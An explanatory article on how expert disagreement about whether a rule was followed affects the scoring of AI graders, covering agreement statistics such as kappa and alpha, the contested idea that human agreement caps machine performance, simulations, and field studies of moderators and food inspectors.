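# Expert disagreement about whether a rule was followed, and what it means for scoring AI graders

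## Labelling whether a rule was followed, and measuring agreement

Rule-adherence labelling means deciding whether a particular case complies with a particular written rule. Content moderators do it when they check posts against a platform's policy, as do food inspectors applying a hygiene code and lawyers comparing a contract with a statute. The result is a label, usually yes or no. AI models now do a good deal of this work. A model used this way is called a grader, or in many papers an "LLM judge", because most are built on large language models (LLMs). Testers usually evaluate a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, meaning people trained to apply the rule. But trained experts often disagree when given the same rule and the same case, which makes it unclear what the comparison measures.

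Suppose a running forum has the rule "Do not harass other members". A member posts a marathon time, and another replies that this is the third such post, that nobody believes it, and that the member should give it a rest. Two trained moderators separately review the reply after someone reports it. One removes it because it singles out a member, accuses them of lying and tells them to be quiet. The other leaves it up because it is a single rude message about something the member chose to post. Both can defend their verdicts from the rule. Volunteer moderators on Reddit also have such disputes, and *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of their disagreements, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones could hide weaknesses in automated moderation.

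### Gold sets

To test a grader on the harassment rule, the forum needs a gold set, which is a collection of cases whose labels the testers treat as correct. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled every post in a collection from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements, a step called adjudication. Platforms also build gold sets with their own staff. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which policy specialists label the gold set, and an AI labeller must reach a minimum quality on it before the platform relies on its labels. The tester runs the grader on the gold set and counts the matching labels, often with separate counts for missed violations and false alarms.

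When the forum adjudicates the marathon reply, it overrules one moderator, and the gold set doesn't record the disagreement. A grader that agrees with the overruled moderator gets the same zero as one that misread the reply. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) distinguishes between noise, which is disagreement that obscures a true label, and signal, which is disagreement that comes from the nature of the task. A majority vote or an adjudicator's ruling treats all disagreement as noise.

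This is why researchers often report how well humans agree with each other alongside the grader's score. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), AI models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service on 84% to 91% of verdicts about whether a post was rude. That is within the range of agreement among the three human parties, the moderation service and two of the researchers, who matched each other on 83% to 92% of verdicts. How reassuring this is depends on why the humans disagreed.

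### Four sources of disagreement

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) divides the causes of disagreement into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey, reports an earlier split into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Most disagreements over yes-or-no verdicts under a written rule fit into four categories: slips, different readings of the facts, different thresholds, and wording that does not settle the case.

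A slip is a label that the person who gave it would withdraw after carefully rereading the case and the rule. For example, the moderator who removed the marathon reply may have been tired and mistaken its author for a repeat offender. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) has a similar category, errors, for labels that depart from the instructions. The only way to find out how many disagreements are slips is to review them. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. At first, they had chosen identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation that the annotators themselves accepted as valid. These percentages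 do not carry over to the forum, because a yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for different answers that are both correct.

Moderators may also agree on what the rule means but read the facts differently. The reply is teasing if the two runners are old friends but hostile if they are strangers, and moderators cannot tell which from the text alone. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a labeller has to know who wrote the text to decide whether it is hate speech. More context can settle this kind of dispute, if someone can get it.

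When the moderators have different thresholds, both may find the reply mildly hostile, but one needs more hostility than that before calling it harassment. Such disagreements run mostly in one direction. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyses a medical example in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from "certain" multiple sclerosis down to doubtful or none. Of 149 Winnipeg patients, the Winnipeg neurologist put 84 in the "certain" class and the New Orleans neurologist put 44 there. The Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist "probable" for 33 records, while the reverse happened 5 times. The Winnipeg neurologist had examined these patients in person, which may explain part of the gap. But the same neurologist was also readier to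 diagnose the New Orleans patients, finding certain or probable disease in 40 of 69, compared with 26 for the New Orleans neurologist.

Finally, the wording of the rule may not settle the case. "Do not harass other members" leaves open whether harassment requires more than one message. Rereading won't resolve this, and neither will more facts about the runners. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes ambiguity as an interaction between a case and the guidelines that leaves even an expert unsure what to do.

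The standard illustration of this comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. People could not communicate with a general word like "vehicle" unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which Hart called its "core of settled meaning". The word also has a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instances but lack others. In those cases a judge cannot deduce the answer and has to take responsibility for a decision. Hart still thought some decisions were better than others. An argument that an airplane is not a vehicle for the purpose of this rule can be sound without being logically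 conclusive, and its soundness depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), doubted that words alone settle even the core cases. In his example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller's point to be that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. Two moderators who agree on the meaning of every word in a rule may likewise give opposite verdicts if one follows its wording and the other its purpose.

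Schauer also recalls that Hart was arguing against the legal realists. Hart thought they had spent so much time on difficult appeals that they took law to be far less certain than it is in everyday use. A forum that built its gold set only from appealed removals would likewise see its harassment rule as less certain than it is.

A case is arguable if informed people applying the rule carefully could defend either verdict. Cases in Hart's penumbra are the clearest examples, but the other sources of disagreement can produce arguable cases too. When nobody can find out whether the runners are friends, either reading of the reply may be defensible. Differences in threshold often come from a gap in the wording, since "harass" doesn't specify how hostile a reply must be. If the forum's guidelines do specify a level, a moderator who applies a different one is mistaken.

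### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two labellers give the same verdict. It can mislead by itself, because labellers who ignore the cases will still agree some of the time. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a textbook page, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, no more than would be expected by chance.

Chance-corrected measures take this expected agreement out. The most common is Cohen's kappa, which Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, write as

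κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the raw agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own base rate (their share of "violation" verdicts) but assigned verdicts at random. If the two labellers flag shares p and q of the cases as violations, then Aₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

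Suppose two moderators review 1,000 posts and agree on 950, a raw agreement of 95%. If each flags 5% of the posts, the expected agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. If each flags half of the posts, the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.90.

| Share each moderator flags | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Expected agreement | Kappa |
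|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 2 | 50 | 948 | 94.7% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 25 | 50 | 925 | 90.5% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 475 | 50.0% | 0.90 |

The drop in kappa reflects real disagreement between the moderators. In the 5% row, each moderator flags 50 posts, but only 25 of them are the same. When one moderator flags a post, the other agrees half the time, and these are the posts that matter most to the forum. Artstein and Poesio show that when violations are rare, kappa is close to this proportion. They defend the low values because labellers can reach high raw agreement on data where one category is much more common, even if they can't tell the categories apart.

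The same effect occurs with AI graders. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, reports high raw agreement between several graders and human annotators but kappas near or below zero, which it attributes largely to the rarity of violations. That may well be the cause, but a set with so few violations offers little evidence that the graders can recognise one.

The make-up of the sample therefore affects kappa as much as the labellers do. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 2.7% of random Bluesky posts were unsafe, the figure used in the table, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's service had already moderated. With 83.7% unsafe posts, 95% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.82. Real moderators would probably agree on more than 95% of a random sample, because most of it is harmless, so the difference in kappa between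 the two samples should be smaller in practice than calculated here.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers, with missing verdicts, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from all the labellers' pooled verdicts, whereas kappa uses each labeller's own base rate. For the two moderators above, alpha and kappa are the same to two decimal places.

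Raw agreement, kappa and alpha can give different results when labellers use different thresholds. Kraus and Kroll ran two AI models designed to screen out controversial questions on 7,795 questions. One model flagged 87 and the other 1,052. Raw agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.09; alpha, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.04. Even if the 1,052 flagged questions had included all 87, kappa would have been only about 0.13. A low kappa can therefore come from two labellers who rank the cases in much the same order but draw the line in different places.

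Many papers describe these numbers in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch, who labelled kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists. Content analysts use a stricter convention, which Artstein and Poesio trace to Krippendorff. Values above 0.8 count as good reliability, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. The grader in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks AI responses for violations of a rubric, reached a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators. That is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but allows only tentative conclusions under the stricter convention. The two Bluesky labellers' kappa of 0.813 was published as "substantial", although Landis and Koch's table makes it "almost perfect".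 In the worked example, the moderators' label changes from "moderate" to "almost perfect" even though their raw agreement stays at 95%.

High agreement does not make the labels right, either. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice, and that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know the project's aims, relying little on the written instructions. On a forum, such agreement would reflect the forum's customs more than the rule.

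### The ceiling claim

Many researchers treat agreement between humans as the upper limit on a machine's performance. They reason that if two moderators agree on 85% of comments, no grader can agree with a moderator on more than 85%. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected explicit statements of this claim from six papers on language processing. None of the six cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service could not find one.

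The six do not all make the same claim. Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", whereas Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim took it to limit "the accuracy of any classifier". One can accept the first claim and reject the second, because unreliable gold labels may stop a tester from telling two excellent graders apart even while both keep improving.

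Versions also differ in whose labels the machine has to match. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the bound from how well single annotators match the pooled answers of all of them, and warns that models may exceed the estimate. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), on the quality of scientific figures, pairs of human raters came within one point of each other on 71.5% of ratings, while an AI agent came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4%. The paper cautions that these are different quantities. A fair comparison needs a matched human baseline, which is how well a held-out expert matches the combined labels of the other experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) asks for a human comparison of this kind.

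The belief that inter-annotator agreement is a ceiling on machine performance affects what people build. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, recount that Hill and colleagues collected a new set of word-similarity judgements in 2015 because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on the older sets. A platform with the same belief might stop improving its grader once it matched the moderators. Richie and colleagues found the claim still being made in medical journals, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors, but they reject it based on simulations.

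## Theory and simulation: when expert disagreement limits a grader's score

A little algebra shows when the ceiling claim holds. Suppose the forum has a large pool of trained moderators and picks one at random to review each reported post. For a given post, let p be the chance that this moderator gives the better-supported verdict, meaning the one that a careful reading of the post and the rule favours. Two moderators who work separately agree if both give that verdict, which has probability p × p, or if both give the other one, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p):

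expert-expert agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A grader that gives the better-supported verdict matches a random moderator with probability p. A grader that gives the other verdict matches with probability 1 − p. It can't do better than the larger of the two:

best possible agreement with one expert = max(p, 1 − p)

For a whole set of posts, both quantities are averages over the posts. If p is 0.9 on every post, two moderators agree on 82% of them, but a grader can agree with a moderator on 90%. The grader can do better because two moderators disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the better-supported verdict, while a grader that always gives that verdict loses points only when the moderator departs from it.

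The ceiling is never lower than the experts' agreement. The two are equal only if every case is either unanimous or an even split.

The ceiling is 1 minus what machine-learning researchers call the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a task. For yes-or-no labels, the Bayes error is the average of min(p, 1 − p), the share of labels that even the best guess gets wrong. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out that a model whose error falls below the Bayes error may have overfitted to the test set.

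### Two populations with the same agreement

In population A, p is 0.8 on every case. Two experts agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases, and the ceiling for a grader scored against one expert is 80%.

In population B, experts are unanimous on 36% of the cases, and their verdicts on the other 64% are effectively random, with a 50/50 split. Two experts therefore agree on all of the unanimous cases and half of the rest, which again makes 68%. But a grader can also match only half of the random verdicts, so its ceiling against one expert is also 68%.

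| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-expert agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Ceiling against one expert | 80% | 68% |
| Ceiling against a majority of three | 89.6% | 68% |
| Ceiling against a majority of five | 94.2% | 68% |
| Another expert's score against a majority of three | 73.8% | 68% |

The ceiling claim is exactly right in B and 12 points too low in A, so an agreement figure alone does not determine the ceiling, but it does narrow the range. If interchangeable experts agree on a share R of cases, the ceiling on a grader's score against one expert lies between R, as in population B, and (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2, as in population A. If two moderators agree on 85% of comments, the ceiling is between 85% and about 92%. If they agree on 95%, it is between 95% and 97.4%.

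Because p measures only how verdicts split, it can't show whether A's moderators know the rule but make mistakes one time in five, or whether B's rule is too vague for most of its posts. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, explain that a post that 60% of raters would remove may be a mild violation, on which people reasonably differ, or a plain violation that is hard to spot. If the coin-flip cases in B are hard to spot, a grader could be right about every one of them and still score 68%, because the disagreement would limit what the tester can measure rather than how good the grader can be.

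The formulas also assume that the experts are interchangeable. Suppose the forum has just two moderators, one strict and one lenient, both perfectly consistent, and 32% of posts fall between their thresholds. They agree on the other 68%. A grader with a threshold between theirs matches both moderators on the posts where they agree and exactly one of them on each disputed post, so its average agreement with the two is 84%. No grader can average higher, because it can match only one moderator on each disputed post. If the forum scores its grader against the strict moderator alone, the grader could reach 100% by learning that moderator's threshold exactly.

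### Scoring against a majority

Testers often score a grader against the majority verdict of several experts. In population A, a majority of three gives the better-supported verdict when all three do (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so the new ceiling is 89.6%. The ceiling keeps rising towards 100% as more experts are added, because experts who independently depart from the better-supported verdict rarely form a majority. In population B, the majority of any number of coin flips is still a coin flip, so adding experts does not raise the ceiling.

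A majority label also flatters the grader in a comparison with the experts. Take a grader for population A that is no better than another expert, so that it gives the better-supported verdict 80% of the time. It matches the majority of three when both give that verdict or neither does:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%

The experts agree with each other on 68%. The grader is by construction exactly as good as one expert, but a tester who compares its 73.8% with that 68% will conclude that it outperforms them. The right comparison is with the matched human baseline, the score of a held-out expert against the other three, which is also 73.8%. The same effect appears in real data. On ratings of code readability, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reports an alpha of 0.28 between an AI judge and the pooled human label, which is above the 0.23 among the humans but below the 0.40 of a held-out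 human.

Scoring above expert-expert agreement is more impressive when the target is a single expert. In population A, a grader that gives the better-supported verdict with probability g scores 0.2 + 0.6g against one expert. A grader as good as an expert therefore scores 68%, and one that gives the better-supported verdict 90% of the time scores 74%. In population B, no grader can expect to score more than 68%, so a reliably higher score rules B out. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark on redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, reports a score above human agreement. When a human annotator preferred one of two submissions, the automated judge preferred the same one 72.4% of the time, more often than two annotators agreed with each other. However, these were preferences rather than verdicts under a rule, and only 154 pairs had more than one annotator, so the human agreement rate is less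 certain than the judge's.

There is also some evidence that majority votes correct individual errors in practice. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people separately evaluated the work of AI agents, then debated their differences, using evidence, until they reached a consensus. The majority vote from their original verdicts differed from the consensus on 6.01% of judgements, less than any single evaluator's verdicts did. This is how population A would behave. However, the consensus came from the same three people, and two evaluators who agree at the start have an advantage in the discussion.

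Resnick and colleagues argue against majority labels in most settings. They recommend scoring the grader against each expert separately and averaging the scores. Their argument concerns how much each mistake should count. Suppose a grader leaves up a post that 90% of moderators would remove. Under single-expert scoring, its expected score on that post is 10% instead of 90%. If 60% would remove the post, its expected score is 40% instead of 60%. Missing the clear violation therefore lowers the expected score by four times as much. Scoring against the majority of a very large panel would penalize both mistakes equally. A forum that cares more about obvious failures than borderline ones should prefer single-expert scoring, even if it believes that every post has a single correct verdict.

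If every post does have a correct verdict and every mistake is equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues find no panel size that they can justify in general. In their example, 96% of raters say yes on a fifth of cases, 10% on two fifths, and 54% on the remaining two fifths. The correct verdict is whatever most raters say. One classifier is right on 74% of cases and another on 64%. Scored against a single rater, they get 61.5% and 61.4%. Scored against the majority of three raters, they get 63.1% and 63.3%, which puts the worse classifier ahead. Most of the better classifier's 10-point lead comes from the 54% cases, where being right hardly affects the score. The reversal is tiny and needs carefully chosen numbers. The more practical worry is that almost the entire lead disappears, which will happen wherever two graders differ mainly on close cases.

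### Estimating the ceiling from several labels

To find the ceiling, a tester has to know how the disagreement is spread over the cases. Ishida and colleagues propose asking several people to label each case, using the share who say yes as an estimate of p, and averaging min(p, 1 − p). The method needs only the labels, not a model or the cases themselves. Ishida and colleagues also apply it to a machine-learning conference's decisions to accept or reject papers.

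With few labels per case, the estimate is too optimistic. If three moderators label posts by flipping coins, they will be unanimous on about a quarter of them, and those posts will look perfectly clear. The rest will split two to one, which looks less even than the true fifty-fifty odds. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the method never overstates the Bayes error on average, so it tends to put the ceiling too high. They also show that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels on clear cases, but only in proportion to the square root of that number on cases near an even split.

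In both population A and population B, experts are unanimous on 52% of cases when each case has three labels. The method estimates that a grader scored against one expert can reach at most 84% in either population.

| Labels per case | Estimated ceiling, population A | Estimated ceiling, population B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| True ceiling | 80% | 68% |

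A tester therefore can't tell which population a gold set came from when it has two or three labels per case, and can barely tell with five. Even with 50, the estimate for B is more than three points too high. The bias is much smaller when most cases are clear. Ushio and colleagues calculate that it is at most 0.28 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels per image.

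For the same photographs, the ceiling was estimated from one set of labels and the model was scored against another. The people who supplied the 50 labels saw shrunken versions of the images, whereas the original labels came largely from the web searches that had found the full-size pictures. The small images were harder to identify, so the new labels disagreed more, and the estimated Bayes error was higher than the error a current model had achieved on the original labels. The model therefore appeared to beat the ceiling. A forum would make the same mistake if it estimated the ceiling from moderators who saw only the reported reply, then scored its grader against moderators who had read the whole thread.

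### The history of the ceiling claim

The first systematic challenge to the claim in language processing was a collection of counterexamples from Boguslav and Cohen. Besides tracing the claim, they had a literature search service look for papers in which a system scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The service found about 100 candidates, of which six met this criterion, reporting 20 such systems in total. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. The tasks ranged from recognising medical entities in clinical notes to detecting deception in recordings of real trials.

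Because the search was for systems that beat the agreement figure, the 20 cases cannot show how often this happens. The other systems in the analysis had a median score of 0.59 against a median agreement of 0.76, so most systems at the time probably fell well short. In the 20 cases, scores rise with agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81), which Boguslav and Cohen take as a sign that the results are not noise. This is weak support, because selecting only systems that score above the agreement figure automatically creates some correlation. When agreement is high, only high scores can be selected.

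Many of the comparisons are also loose in the ways already described. Most compare a system's F1 (which combines the share of its flags that are correct and the share of true items it finds) to a measure of agreement between two annotators. The two are comparable only under certain conditions, and the annotators may not have been scored against the same target as the system. The best of the six examples is a 2015 competition on extracting timelines from clinical notes, where many systems equalled or beat the agreement between two annotators. A few also beat a more closely matched measure, the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who had the final say on the labels.

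A counterexample shows that a ceiling can be exceeded but doesn't explain why, so Richie and colleagues ran simulations. In their first experiment, each case is a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of two annotators says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A case with a large positive x almost always gets a yes, and a case near zero is a coin flip. Both annotators label the same 100 test cases. They also label 500 training cases each, from which a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns to predict the label. Richie and colleagues ran this 100 times and compared the model's average agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. The model scored higher on both measures, with an F1 of 0.67 versus 0.58 for the annotators and a kappa of 0.35 versus 0.16.

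The formulas at the start of this section predict this. Averaged over the distribution of x, two experts agree about 59% of the time, and a model can agree with a single expert at most about 67% of the time. Since the two verdicts are equally common here, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.17 and 0.35. The model reaches its ceiling because it learns which verdict is more likely on each case and gives that verdict every time.

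The second experiment makes the setting harder for the model in four ways. The annotators can have different thresholds, be more consistent (which raises their agreement to realistic levels), and use a second piece of information that the model never sees. The model can also choose its verdicts with some randomness, as the annotators do. Richie and colleagues tried 54 combinations, with 400 runs of each, and the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of them.

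In all eight of the others, the annotators had information that the model lacked. In seven of these, the model was also noisy. In the eighth it was not, but the annotators were at their most consistent, shared the same threshold and relied most heavily on the hidden information. The model still won without that information in a setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, where the annotators were at their most consistent (with a kappa of 0.61 between them), their thresholds differed slightly and the hidden information mattered only a little. Differences in threshold helped the model because it learned a threshold between the two annotators' and so agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other, like the grader that sits between the strict and the lenient moderator.

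Richie and colleagues concede that their results may seem obvious, and mathematically they are. The results apply to an AI grader only as far as it resembles the simulated model, which learned from labels by the same two annotators who later tested it. A language model that works from the text of a harassment rule may have no such training and may lean towards a verdict that few of the forum's moderators would give. It may also lack context, such as the history between the two runners, and in the simulations, missing context was the main reason a model fell short. In these cases, the grader scores below the agreement figure because of its own shortcomings rather than a ceiling set by expert disagreement.

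### Inferring accuracy from agreement

If every case has a correct verdict, agreement can also provide an estimate of how accurate the experts are, without anyone knowing the correct verdicts. Suppose each expert is right with the same probability a on every case and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.68 gives a = 0.8, so 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy. (The equation also has the solution 0.2, which one can dismiss if the experts are better than chance.)

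*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) replaces this estimate with bounds that need weaker assumptions. Two experts who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the probability that both are right. If one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, this probability is at least the product of their accuracies, so the experts' average accuracy is at most the square root of the agreement. For 68% agreement, the bound is 82.5%. This is slightly higher than the 80% estimate because the bound ignores cases where two experts agree because both are wrong.

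The second bound sets a minimum for the model's accuracy. If the model is at least as likely to give the correct verdict as to repeat the error on cases where the human label is wrong, then its true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the human labels. A grader that matches the majority label on 85% of cases would therefore be at least 85% accurate. If the experts agree with each other on 68% of cases, their average accuracy is at most 82.5%. On these assumptions, a tester can show from the experts' imperfect labels alone that a grader is more accurate than the average expert.

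Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers looked at 100 images and named the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. They then applied the bounds to published results on two language tasks. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, average human accuracy was at most 87.9%, and the best model agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of cases. They calculated over 99.9% confidence that the model was better than the average annotator. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best model also led, but the confidence was only 62%. These confidence figures account only for sampling error and depend on the assumptions holding, which Xu and colleagues advise checking by collecting a small number of correct labels.

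The simple estimate fails when some cases are harder than others, because the experts' errors cluster on the hard cases. If every coin-flip case in population B has a correct verdict, the experts are right on 36% + 32% = 68% of cases, not the 80% that the independence formula implies. The bound of 82.5% still holds, but it is far from the true value.

A shared misreading does more damage. Suppose the training for moderators in population A left out an exception to the rule that applies to a fifth of the cases, and 80% of moderators now give the wrong verdict on those cases. Agreement is still 68%, because p² + (1 − p)² is the same for 0.2 as for 0.8, but the moderators' accuracy drops to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A grader that is right on every case scores 73.8% against a majority of three. A grader that shares the misreading scores 89.6%, the highest score possible, although it is right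 on only 80% of cases. The second bound also fails, since it would put this grader's accuracy at 89.6% or higher.

Resnick and colleagues give a simpler version. If 90% of the gold labels are right, a perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right on only 80% of cases can get the same score if it repeats every wrong label and makes mistakes on another 10%. We can't tell the two apart from the score without an assumption about how the classifier's errors relate to the labellers'. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that these errors are unrelated. This assumption is riskiest when the grader has learned from the same experts' labels, or from people who had the same training.

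How much it matters to assume that errors are independent depends on the error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two readers who err on 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they make the same mistake on 0.5% of these claims. If the less accurate reader also makes every mistake the better one makes, they share mistakes on 5% of the claims, ten times as many, even though each reader's accuracy is the same. This matters for the common practice of checking one AI grader against another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five AI judges with three humans. On a rubric for task quality, the judges' agreement with the humans was 88% of the humans' agreement with each other. On two more subjective rubrics it was 58% and 66%, well below the judges' agreement with each other.

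Some shared errors can be detected from the verdicts alone. If errors are independent, the verdicts of any three labellers are enough to work out how accurate each of them is. Four labellers form four such trios, and *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) compares the estimates from each. In its experiments, errors were nearly uncorrelated when the estimates agreed and strongly correlated when they conflicted. The test can detect two labellers who share a habit that the other two lack. It would miss the forgotten exception, because all the moderators had the same training and every trio would produce the same wrong estimates, so someone would have to compare the verdicts with the rule itself to find the error.

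### What wrong gold labels do to a perfect grader

If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, a perfect grader scores 1 − e. A grader with accuracy g whose errors are independent of the label errors scores g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect grader scores 90% and a 95% accurate grader scores 86%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four.

Resnick and colleagues calculate how a classifier that is right 99% of the time would score against raters who make mistakes. In their noisiest scenario, raters wrongly reject 20% of true positives and wrongly accept 30% of true negatives, which gives a kappa of 0.25 between raters. The classifier scores 74% against one rater and 88% against the majority of five. In the least noisy scenario, the raters' kappa is 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but the classifier still scores only 94% against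 one rater. The five-point drop from 99% is due entirely to rater error.

When violations are rare, a few wrong labels do much more harm to the separate counts of missed violations and false alarms than to raw agreement. Suppose the forum's gold set has 1,000 posts, of which 50 really break the harassment rule, and 2% of the labels are wrong in each direction. One violation is then labelled "allowed", and 19 harmless posts are labelled "violation". A perfect grader flags only the 50 real violations. It agrees with the gold set on 98% of posts, but it has flagged only 49 of the 68 posts labelled as violations. The forum would record that its grader misses 28% of harassment, although it misses none.

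## Controlled comparisons: several trained people judge the same case

The highest score a grader can get depends on how experts' verdicts split from case to case. Everyday records rarely show this, because each case usually goes to one person. In New York, one immigration judge granted 6% of asylum applications and another granted 91% (Ho, *Does Peer Review Work?*, 2017). The system assigns cases without regard to their merits, so differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap that wide. But averages don't show disagreements that cancel out, and two judges who each grant half of their applications might agree on every case or on none. Several people have to judge the same case separately to show how often they agree.

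### Two inspectors in one restaurant

Ho mainly reports an experiment of this kind with the food-safety inspectors of Seattle and King County, Washington, who check restaurants against a health code. The researchers randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review, while the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, but each scored the violations separately before they compared results. The pairs visited full-service establishments outside either inspector's usual area, according to *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017), slides by the manager who ran the trial with Ho.

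Ho reports that the two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, even though they saw the same conditions. In one restaurant, both saw Caesar salad dressing made with raw, unpasteurised eggs, but they disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho attributes the disagreements partly to different views of how serious a risk was and partly to different readings of the code. The federal model code is nearly 800 pages long, and health codes contain phrases such as "adequate spacing" between foods, which leave much to the inspector's judgement.

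The pairs also met their colleagues every week to iron out differences. Inspectors outside the programme may therefore disagree more often than this.

### What the 60% counts

Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, write that inspectors "cited major code items differently in 60 percent of inspections". An inspection counts towards the 60% if the inspectors differed on even one major item, so the figure is not the rate of disagreement on individual items. Each inspection also gives many chances for a difference. The supplement to Ashwood, Elias and Ho's *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (2021), which analyses the same trial, covers 378 joint inspections with 52 possible violations in each, or 19,656 pairs of verdicts.

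If two inspectors agree on each of the 52 items with probability q, and the items are independent, their results match completely with probability q⁵². The table also covers 26 items, because "major code items" may leave out some of the 52.

| Agreement on each item | Identical inspections, 52 items | Identical inspections, 26 items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7% | 26% |
| 96.5% | 16% | 40% |
| 98% | 35% | 59% |
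| 99% | 59% | 77% |

For 40% of inspections to match, the inspectors would have to agree on 98.3% of verdicts if all 52 items count, or 96.5% if only half do. The supplement supports a similar figure. The fit of its simplest regression depends almost entirely on how rare disagreement was, and it implies that the inspectors agreed on about 96.5% of all items, which means differing on nearly two of the 52 in an average inspection. Disagreements are probably also concentrated in some inspections, because a dirty kitchen gives two inspectors more to disagree about than a clean one.

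An AI grader tested on these inspections could therefore match a human inspector on more than 95% of items but on fewer than half of whole inspections. As with rare violations on the forum, the first figure makes the grader look better than it is, because most of the agreement is on items that neither the grader nor the inspector cites.

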